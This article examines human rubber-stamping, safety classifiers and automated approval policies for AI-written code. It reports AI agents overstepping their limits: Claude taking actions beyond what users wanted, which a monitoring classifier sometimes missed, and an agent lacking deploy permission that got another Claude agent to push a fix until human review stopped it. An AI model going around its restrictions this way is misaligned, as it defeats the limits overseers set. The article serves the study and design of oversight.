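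Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue or habit would explain the decline, but if the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of it comes from differences between testers. The post doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command, so it's unclear how much this matters.

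The experiment's published results also leave out harmless commands, so they don't show how often the testers or the classifier refused something safe. According to Anthropic's earlier post, a previous version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from the company's own staff, so it wasn't scoring well simply by blocking everything.

The earlier post also reports a worse result, from a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Planted commands that are clearly dangerous may be easier to judge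 than real ones, just as the artificial bugs in Mahmud's test were easier than the real ones.

### How much the person added to the classifier

A team could ask both a person and the classifier, and stop a command if either objects. Because both judged the same commands, we can work out how well this would have worked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
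| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them. Together, the classifier and people would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but every user would have to answer every prompt.

The main reason for this poor result is that the testers caught so little overall, and correlated errors explain only a little of it. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have found about 16 of the 116, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. If careful people had caught 60% of those misses, the pair would have stopped 95.6% of the commands and cut the number that got through from 116 to about 46.

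There are good reasons to expect more from careful code reviewers than from these testers. Permission prompts interrupt people dozens or hundreds of times a day in the middle of other work, while a reviewer's task is to judge the change and put their name to the decision. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing of their own at risk, whereas a reviewer often knows the program and will have to live with the result. The rejected plans also suggest that people pay attention when decisions are larger and less frequent.

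But code review is at a disadvantage in some ways. The danger in the experiment was visible in a single command, whereas the shop's invoicing bug is in a file outside the diff. A reviewer facing a long queue of AI-written changes may also start treating them much as the testers treated prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. The company didn't assign users to the two modes at random, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves. It still advises people to personally review Claude's actions when these involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It wrote in an earlier post that the classifier is not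 a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes.

Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. This may be riskier than approving without reading, but it isn't rubber-stamping, because the user knows that nobody is checking.

### Reviewers who say they are stricter with AI

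Two papers from October 2026 point the other way. They come from a single survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, so they count as one piece of evidence. About 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report that 61.1% require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one, while 27.6% require about the same and 11.3% require less. The last two rows of the table come from the companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

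| What respondents said they would do | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve in that situation and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Probably accept a documentation change that passes CI, without further explanation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
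| Probably accept a restructuring that claims to leave behaviour unchanged, on the same terms | 52.3% | 19.7% |

If reviewers behave like this, rubber stamps should be rarer on AI-written code, because nobody can reason through the critical cases without examining the change. One respondent, describing the shift, said "I stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions", which implies that they used to only skim those parts.

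The survey's design probably exaggerates the differences. Each question about human-written changes appeared directly above its AI version, so respondents could see the comparison. In the question about changes that pass CI, the AI version also referred specifically to a human explanation. The researchers therefore treat the gaps in the last two rows as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Respondents may also have pictured a familiar colleague when asked about human-written changes and a stranger's careless submission when asked about AI-written ones.

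In the Microsoft experiment, Butler and colleagues kept the code the same and randomly varied whether the description said that the author had used AI. The label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. They did rate the same code higher when the author was described as a senior engineer. Rahman and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers accepted code revisions at about the same rate whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex and therefore took more work to examine carefully.

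These experiments don't refute the survey. The Microsoft label described a person who had used AI, whereas the survey asked about changes that AI had mostly generated. Almost all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may not have noticed the label. Some observed behaviour also supports the survey. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. This could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the code had more problems.

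GitHub records show less human involvement than the survey might suggest. Among reviewed pull requests in the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, 8% of those from agents and 25% of those from people were reviewed by humans without AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines in AI research repositories had fallen by more than half since early 2024. These figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

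### Why reports and behaviour can differ

Some of the gap may come from reviewers overstating how careful they are, but honest answers could produce it too. The survey asked what reviewers do when they remain uncertain about part of a change, and a reviewer has to examine a change before he can notice any uncertainty. Someone who skims the shop's diff finds nothing doubtful and approves it, even though he would sincerely say that he blocks doubtful changes.

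Reviewers can also demand more evidence from authors while examining the code less themselves. Before they start reviewing an AI-written pull request, 66.5% of the respondents want CI or the tests to pass and 56.9% want a clear description. These are sensible requirements, but an AI agent can write a fluent description and tests that repeat its own mistake. A reviewer who skips the code because these requirements are met has lowered his own standard of review.

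Approval records also reflect how many pull requests a reviewer has to get through in a week, whereas a survey answer describes how someone would handle one change. In the survey, 57.7% of respondents reported a moderate or significant increase in pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A reviewer who can reason through the critical cases of three changes a day may not manage it for fifteen, even with the same standards.

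Strict reviewers can also look inactive in the data. If a reviewer refuses to start on a vague AI-written change, as many respondents say they do, the pull request appears on GitHub without a human review. Duma and colleagues found no review on 61% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in their full sample. People may have refused to look at some of these and merged others unread. Neither group counts as rubber-stamp approvals, because nobody recorded an approval in review.

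None of these studies planted faults in pull requests that people were approving for their jobs, so they don't establish what share of code approvals are rubber stamps. The 13.6% from the permission prompts shows how bad approvals can get when people give them constantly and have little at stake. To measure its own rate, a team could ask its reviewers what they check before they approve, then plant a few faults that those checks would reveal.

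## What happens to a team's reviews when AI joins them

A planted fault tests one reviewer on one change. A team that adds an AI reviewer also needs to know whether its reviews get better or worse overall. That depends on how many defects escape review, how long authors wait for a decision, how deeply people discuss changes, and how much they learn about each other's code.

An AI reviewer can improve some results of code review and worsen others. If the shop lets one handle every small change, authors get decisions within minutes, and perhaps no more bugs escape than before. But the colleague who used to read those changes no longer learns from them where the delivery rule is in the code.

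No single study covers all four. *Automated Code Review In Practice* followed three software projects at Beko, a home appliance maker. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* is the company's account of its own incidents.

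| | Escaped defects | Time to decision | Depth of discussion | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | No | Time until a pull request closes | Human comments per pull request | One survey question |
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Days per 1,000 changed lines | Rounds of requested changes | Whether authors keep getting the same reviewer |
| He and colleagues | Reverts and follow-up fixes | Time from first commit to merge or closure | Approvals with and without a comment | No |
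| Honeycomb | Incidents | No | No | No |

### An early trial at Beko

A study of Beko's AI reviewer covered 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of them from after the tool arrived. The tool ran on GPT-4, so the results are dated. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Human reviewers wrote 0.31 comments per pull request before the tool arrived and 0.28 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the AI reviewer wrote 3.65.

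These averages conceal large differences between the projects.

| Project | Time to close, before and after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min, 4 h 38 min | 0.14, 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min, 3 h 7 min | 0.37, 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min, 30 h 51 min | 0.50, 0.49 |

Only Project 2 got faster, and its human reviewers almost stopped commenting. Perhaps the AI's comments already covered what they would have raised, or perhaps they left the review to it. One Beko employee worried colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The study can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't count the bugs that escaped. It also had no comparison group, and much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on leave.

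### Faster decisions in 207 open-source projects

Zhong and colleagues had far more data, with 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. They started with 2,490 active projects and kept those with more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each of three periods. A project's first period ends when an AI reviewer first takes part in a review. The second ends when an AI agent, a reviewer that can look up other code and run tools, first takes part. The third runs until February 2026.

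The projects fell into three groups according to how they adopted AI review. The last two columns compare the first period with the third.

| Adoption of AI review | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI reviewer, second and third periods | Days per 1,000 changed lines | Pull requests with a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8%, 36% | 8.5, 6.0 | 84%, 86% |
| Heavy from the start | 22% | 91%, 93% | 5.4, 5.3 | 84%, 88% |
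| Heavy once agents arrived | 32% | 19%, 76% | 10.4, 5.9 | 81%, 84% |

Decisions became significantly faster in the first and last groups. The middle group was already the fastest before it used AI, so it had less room to improve.

Dividing review time by the number of changed lines can exaggerate the speedup. A 100-line change that takes a day to review scores 10 days per 1,000 lines. If an AI agent writes the same change in 200 lines and the review still takes a day, the score drops to 5. But the share of reviews that took more than two days also fell, so at least some of the speedup is probably real.

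The "warning signs" are what the researchers call review smells, and they are the study's measure of quality. There are six:

- the decision takes more than two days
- the change exceeds 500 lines
- reviewers request changes more than three times
- the description is empty or gives no context
- nobody but the author takes part
- one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests

None of these signs is a defect, and more than 80% of pull requests showed at least one before AI was involved. Only the last, repeated use of the same reviewer, became significantly more common. In the group that used AI heavily from the start, it rose from 46% of pull requests to about 70%.

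The rule behind this warning sign also counts AI reviewers. If the shop sets up an AI reviewer to comment on everything, it will handle every pull request from every author, and all of them will show the sign, even if the same people read the same code as before. The study therefore found no gain in review quality to match the gain in speed, but it also provides little evidence that quality fell.

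The study is observational, which limits what it can show about causes. All 207 projects adopted AI reviewers, so there is no comparison group without them. Over the same years, AI also began to write much of the code, models improved, and people joined and left. Within each project, people also chose which pull requests an agent reviewed, and those may have been quicker to review anyway. Zhong and colleagues describe their results as associations.

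They offer a plausible reason for the speed. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents inspected the code in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. That comment was a rubber stamp if colleagues took it to mean someone had examined the code closely.

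*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) suggests that AI review can also create more work. The study used GitHub's launch of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment, measuring the change in projects that adopted the reviewer against the change in a comparison group over the same period (difference-in-differences). Pull requests from people merged faster after adoption, but people also submitted more of them at first, which raised the maintainers' workload. Later, people submitted fewer, while automated accounts kept submitting more, and the automated accounts' pull requests took longer to merge. Most of these accounts were simple bots that follow fixed rules, so this result is weak evidence about AI agents.

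In their survey, Newman and colleagues also found that developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may have been the first to try AI review.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month, and gave them a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

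The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, allowed for trends that affected everyone, and estimated that the tools multiplied output by about 1.5. Other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

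The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests, partly because more people were writing them, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* also reports these figures, attributing them to researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford who published their work on July 1, 2026. The universities, the date and all four percentages match He and colleagues, so the article describes the same study and isn't separate evidence. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI.

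People reviewed more than before, even though the percentage fell. The table shows what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, assuming the first coverage figures apply to that time.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

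People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Like other data from activity logs, these counts are only a rough guide to how closely people read.

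Overall decision times can also be misleading, because they can recover while reviews involving people remain slower than before. At first, 90% of the merged pull requests that a person had commented on were finished within about 63 hours. That figure rose to 114 hours as volume grew, and was still about 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all merged pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more and more of them were merged without a comment from a person.

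The decline in human review isn't universal. Across 224 organisations with AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

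Some projects seem to choose which AI-written changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes unreviewed. These projects skipped review for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. The rate for people's changes was between 8% and 14% across all types. A bad test can let many later bugs through, even though it may look harmless.

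Trellis, a company with four developers, reports a milder change than the one He and colleagues observed. After it adopted an AI coding tool, it merged 55% more pull requests a month. Human reviewers asked for an average of 0.84 changes on each pull request they reviewed, down from 0.89. The developers merged more low-risk work without review, and AI reviewers' share of all review comments rose from 31% to about half. Because the team is so small, one developer's habits can affect all of these figures.

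### Whether a flat revert rate means quality held

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly as the company's output grew. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%.

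The researchers take the flat rate of undone changes as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would have had to undo more changes if AI review had let many more bugs through. This is reasonable for bugs that quickly break something. The rate is much weaker evidence about other bugs, so it doesn't show that the company lost nothing by having people read less of its code.

Developers mostly revert a change when they notice the problem soon. If a customer of the shop complains about an invoice six weeks after the merge, other changes may already depend on the new delivery rule, and the owner still wants free delivery from 50 euros. The developer will correct the invoicing code and leave the original change in place, so the bug won't be counted in the revert rate.

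An invented example shows how much the rate can miss.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged in a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious defect | 40 | 120 |
| Defective changes that developers revert | 10 | 20 |
| Defective changes that developers repair later | 30 | 100 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

The share of defective changes has risen from 4% to 6%, and their number has tripled, but the revert rate hasn't moved.

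He and colleagues therefore looked at bug fixes too. They estimate that AI use raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. This could mean that the new code had more bugs, or that developers had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. Some of the increase may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, since the researchers classified pull requests mainly by title.

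In another test, the researchers checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code soon after merging an AI-written change. Developers did so more often than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so they were apparently just busier. However, the test counted only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it missed later fixes and those by colleagues.

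Adding many simple changes can also lower the revert rate, just as approving only low-risk changes keeps a machine's incident count low. Honeycomb makes a similar point about Intercom, a customer-service software company that reported reverting 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. If AI gets the easier work, people are left with the changes most likely to fail, so a tenfold difference is weak evidence of who writes better code.

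A team that merges more changes will have more failures even if its failure rate stays the same. At a 2% rate, it has 20 failures in 1,000 changes and 50 in 2,500. Customers and on-call engineers are affected by all 50.

Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, describes this happening to itself. On its busiest weekdays it merged about 30 pull requests in early 2025 and about 74 in April 2026. It had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. It was merging about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before, so the same rate of incidents per pull request would have produced about 46 incidents a quarter. The first quarter was well below that and the second somewhat above, for a total of 85 compared with an expected 93 or so.

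Honeycomb concludes that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. Two quarters of data can't firmly establish this, especially since incidents rose by two thirds from the first quarter to the second while the number of pull requests barely changed. That jump may be chance, or changes made in the winter may have caused incidents in the spring. After the first quarter alone, incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than the number of changes, so a study that ended then would have reported a better result.

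No machine was approving pull requests at Honeycomb in this period, so automated approval can't explain the increase. The company says it had no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits safeguards that limit the damage from bad changes. But in a list of goals, Honeycomb notes that the incident workload already needs correcting.

A better test of quality would trace each bug fix to the change that caused the bug, as the "Fixes:" tags in Linux allow, and count these fixes for at least several months. It would then compare changes that a person reviewed with similar ones that only a machine reviewed. He and colleagues couldn't do this because their revert figures don't link a revert to the change it undoes.

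### What a team loses when fewer people read the code

Reviews also spread knowledge, as Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. If an AI reviewer had approved the shop's change, only the author would know the delivery rule, and even she might not know it well if an AI agent had written the code for her.

Most of the evidence that this kind of learning is declining comes from surveys and interviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of developers agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. 44% said that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting a change, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI makes it so quick to build a design and try it out that nobody discusses it first. Any discussion then has to happen in the review.

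The Beko survey was more positive. Nine of its 22 respondents saw no effect of the AI reviewer on knowledge sharing, and eight saw a positive one. But people at Beko still reviewed the code in addition to the AI, so the survey doesn't show what happens when AI review replaces a human reviewer.

Newcomers may lose the most. Kamalı and colleagues warn that AI review could damage the informal guidance that senior developers give in pull request discussions. *On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests that some of this guidance is already missing. It reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects got no review or comment from anyone but the author. AI-assisted changes from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When changes were written without AI, contributors without ownership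 waited longer. The developers who knew the code least therefore seem to have received the least feedback from its most knowledgeable developers, though some discussion may have taken place in chat, where the researchers couldn't see it.

Teams also share responsibility for code less when AI reviews it. A colleague who reviews a change takes some responsibility for it and expects the author to do the same for him another day. Newman and colleagues cite research by Alami and colleagues, who found that AI review tools weaken a team's collective accountability, partly because they remove this exchange. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed also thought that authors feel less ownership of code that AI wrote. If AI also reviews that code, the author may barely know the change, and the reviewer can't be held responsible for it.

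Keeping people in the reviews doesn't necessarily prevent this. One team at Honeycomb felt that its work had become an endless stream of reviews, with new code arriving faster than anyone could absorb it. Its members also drifted into fixed roles. Reviewers had no time to write code, while people waiting for a review could start another task and submit more code. In a team like that, knowledge may flow mostly to the reviewers.

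A team could accept some of this loss, because not everyone needs to know every file and an AI system can explain unfamiliar code on request. Teams can also share knowledge outside review, for example by discussing designs before writing code. Kamalı and colleagues suggest building prompts into the review process to get people to talk to each other.

But an explanation on request helps only someone who knows what to ask. The person most likely to catch the shop's bug is a colleague who remembers seeing the 50-euro rule in the invoicing code, perhaps from reviewing a change there last year. If people stop reading such changes, nobody will have that memory the next time the rule changes. Escaped defects could therefore increase long after the team stops reading changes, too late to be detected by a study that counts reverts in the first year.

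None of these studies tested what developers know about their team's code. A team could test this with little effort by picking a recent change each month and asking someone other than its author to explain what it does and what else depends on it.

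## Rules for letting a machine approve, and who answers for the result

When a team has more changes than its members can read, it will merge some unread. The team can let tired reviewers decide which ones, or it can write rules for which changes a machine may approve. An approval under such rules is a delegated approval.

### Comments, blocks, approvals and merges

A team can give a machine four powers. The table assumes a repository that normally requires one approval.

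| Power | What the machine can do | If it overlooks a serious bug |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Post comments | A person still has to approve the change and may catch the bug |
| Blocking check | Stop a merge until someone deals with its findings | A person still has to approve the change and may catch the bug |
| Counted approval | Supply the required approval | Nobody else has to approve, but a person still decides to merge |
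| Automatic merging | Merge a change once it meets every requirement | Nobody has to look at the change again |

A blocking check can only make merging harder. Its mistakes waste time, but they don't let through code that would otherwise have been stopped, unless people rely on the check and read less carefully. A machine approval that counts toward the merge requirement takes the place of a person's approval, so it makes merging easier.

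Automatic merging involves no judgement about the code, but it removes the moment when a developer returns to press the merge button and might notice something. If a machine can both approve and merge, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes about Anthropic's new product.

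### From GitHub's 2022 setting to Claude Approvals

In 2022, GitHub treated approval by an automated workflow as a loophole. A developer could set up a GitHub Actions job to approve her own pull request, which met the approval requirement even though no other user had reviewed the change. GitHub added a setting that let administrators block these approvals, but allowed them by default because blocking them would have broken existing workflows.

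Copilot's approvals, which GitHub introduced in September 2026, are off by default. An enterprise's managers can forbid them or leave the choice to each of its organisations. An organisation can decide for all its repositories or let their administrators choose. According to GitHub, repository administrators can also restrict Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, so the shop could let it approve only help pages.

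The coding-tool company Cursor already had something similar in June. Tech Dev Notes' *Approval Agents* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation, describes agents that approve a pull request if it meets a team's criteria and otherwise assign reviewers. The documentation adds that the agents do not replace a full code review.

Anthropic changed its position on machine approval during 2026. In March, it wrote that its Code Review product wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". On November 23, it announced Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents in beta. PR Steward repairs failing checks and responds to comments but can't approve or merge. Claude Approvals can approve a change if the team's written policy allows it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, the company warns that the service "may miss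 bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

### What an approval policy contains

The most detailed published policy comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews changes and merges some of them without a person. Its rules vary with who or what wrote the change.

Some changes come from a fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere, such as reorganising import statements. Meta's engineers vet the program once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without an AI review of each. Changes by an AI agent that follows a standard set of instructions face stricter conditions. Over the previous 60 days, changes made with those instructions must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of them. RADAR also limits how many changes it merges a day from each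 set of instructions, although the limit can be as high as 2,000.

A change written by a person qualifies for RADAR only if the author has a suitable role and is part of an on-call rotation. RADAR cannot be used on some code, regardless of who wrote the change, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

A machine-learning model then scores most eligible changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. By default, a person's change has to be among the 5% with the lowest scores. For AI agents the limit is usually 20%, or 50% if their instructions have a good safety record. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts a change only if every part belongs to a category Meta regards as safe, such as removing unused code, and if the reviewer reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Models often sound as sure when they are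 wrong as when they are right, so the confidence requirement may not add much.

RADAR also has an intermediate option for changes written by people. If a change passes the first set of checks, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Only a change that also passes a second, stricter set needs no human review.

Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts changes by risk and requires more human approvals for riskier ones. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to spend as little human review time as possible without increasing reverts or incidents. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of their post, describes three tiers. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and features that only employees see, need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes and changes to sensitive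 parts, such as the automatic updater, need one person's approval. The riskiest code needs two. A classifier assigns the tier, and a second classifier can call for a human reviewer even when the tier doesn't require one.

Every finding from the team's AI reviewer blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the comment with a reason. This guards against cases where the reviewer detects a bug and still approves the change, but it can't help with bugs the reviewer doesn't report.

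When someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". It dismisses human approvals only if the optional setting for stale approvals is on, so a team should switch it on.

Reviewing every new version can start a loop in which an AI agent fixes one finding and the next review produces another. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 review rounds overnight. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* reports that the developer eventually stopped the loop.

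Such a loop is expensive and gives a bad change many chances to pass. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a certain bug 5% of the time. If every review were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 approved it would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Repeated reviews by the same model are far from independent, so the real chance is lower, but a team should still limit the number of rounds and then hand the change to a person.

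A policy also needs a rule for cases in which a check didn't run or the reviewer couldn't open a file, because otherwise a failed review can look like a clean one. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* describes a cautious default, which requires approval if a rule is invalid, if GitLab can't evaluate it, or if a security scanner named in the policy produces no report. A team can apply the same default to AI reviewers, but only for gaps that software can detect. For example, if an AI reviewer reads a shop's website code but not the invoicing code that also matters, no error message will appear.

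**The policy file.** According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, Claude Approvals becomes active once a repository's default branch, the shared version of the code, contains a policy file. If a system took its rules from the branch under review, a developer could loosen those rules in the same pull request they were meant to restrict. Changes to the policy therefore need human approval, as do changes to the reviewer's instructions and the CI configuration.

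A machine can also get around a restriction by asking another machine to act for it. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated failures but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review step stopped this. Clinton's lesson was to define an agent's limits by what it can access and do, including its access to other agents, because instructions alone had not been enough.

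### One policy and three changes

Suppose the shop adopts this policy:

- A machine may approve an employee's changes to the text of help pages if CI passes and a complete AI review leaves no open findings.
- Changes to what the shop does need one person's approval. If they affect prices, that person must be an owner of the invoicing code.
- Changes to login, payments or customer data need two people's approval, and one of them must be responsible for security.
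- A new commit cancels every approval. After three rounds of AI review, a person takes over.
- If a check is missing or the category is unclear, the stricter rule applies.
- Two people must approve any change to this policy, the CI configuration or the AI reviewer's instructions.

A support employee corrects a help page that still promises free delivery "above 50 euros" to say "from 50 euros". Only text has changed and the checks pass, so the machine approves within minutes. If the employee then adds a script that greets customers by name, the new commit cancels the approval, and the change no longer counts as text-only. The machine could be wrong even about the original fix, because the invoices still charge for delivery at exactly 50 euros. But a misleading sentence is easy to correct, and the shop has decided to accept a few of them.

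Help Net Security reports a case at Anthropic in which documentation confused a customer by implying that a certain key could retrieve usage data. A product manager asked an AI agent whether anyone was working on the problem, and the agent opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no blocking issue, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed the change, and it was merged the same evening.

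The new delivery rule is a product change of one altered line and a short test. A policy based on size alone would treat it as trivial, as Cloudflare's system would when choosing how many agents to run. Because the change affects prices, the shop's policy requires an owner of the invoicing code to approve it. She is the person most likely to remember that her code has its own copy of the rule. In the original example, a colleague approved the change with the bug, and a policy that accepted any colleague's approval would have let it through.

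This depends on someone or something recognising that the change affects prices. A list of file paths is predictable, but it can miss a pricing rule kept in a file with a general name like "checkout page". A language model can judge what the code does, but it can be mistaken or misled by the description of the change. The shop could use both and follow the stricter answer.

A developer changes one number so that customers stay logged in for 30 days instead of 30 minutes. No test covers this, and an AI reviewer may find no bug because the code does what the description says. The shop still needs two people to decide whether the longer login is an acceptable risk for customers who use shared computers. The AI reviewer can comment on the change or block it, but its approval doesn't count.

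### What companies report

Three companies have published results from their own systems.

| | How much they delegate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | Low-risk changes need no human approval | Merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, and the share reverted fell by over 40% |
| Assembled | 43% of merges over three weeks | Merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times the level before coding agents, and reverts stayed at 0.8% |
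| Meta | 331,720 merged changes | The revert rate was a third, and the incident rate a fiftieth, of the rate for other changes |

If Anthropic's team merged exactly twice as much and reverted a share 40% smaller, the number of reverts still rose by 20%. That would be a good result for twice the output. But the team releases most new features behind switches that it can turn off without reverting the change. If it handled more problems that way over the summer, the reverted share would have fallen even without better code. The team also watches incident rates, but the headline figures cover only merges and reverts. Anthropic calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process", so the figures are not a test of automated approval.

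Willison (2026) reported in July that people still manually reviewed critical changes to Claude Code, based on a public conversation with two members of the team.

Assembled, which sells customer support software, built an approver because agents were producing more code than its people could review. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that the median wait for a first review had grown from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now review each change separately. A third agent combines the two reviews and applies a policy that excludes pull requests of 1,000 lines or more and any change to authentication, billing or permissions. A review takes a median of eight minutes and costs about $3.57.

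The 0.8% covers all of Assembled's pull requests, so it doesn't show how the automatically approved ones did. With 2.4 times as many merges, a steady revert rate also means about 2.4 times as many reverts. Bugs reported per week fell by 27%, which is more encouraging, but Wang warns that bugs take time to surface and that the period was too short to be conclusive.

Wang also found that engineers began to write better descriptions, add screenshots and split large changes into smaller ones to fit the policy. Most of this is welcome, but splitting has a risk because each part may qualify as harmless even when the parts cause a bug together.

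Meta's selection of low-risk changes could account for much of why its figures look the most impressive. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate is about a thirteenth of the flagged group's ((40/90) ÷ (60/10)), even before any review. RADAR selects more strictly than this and adds other filters, so a fiftieth might be possible even if its AI reviewer did very little.

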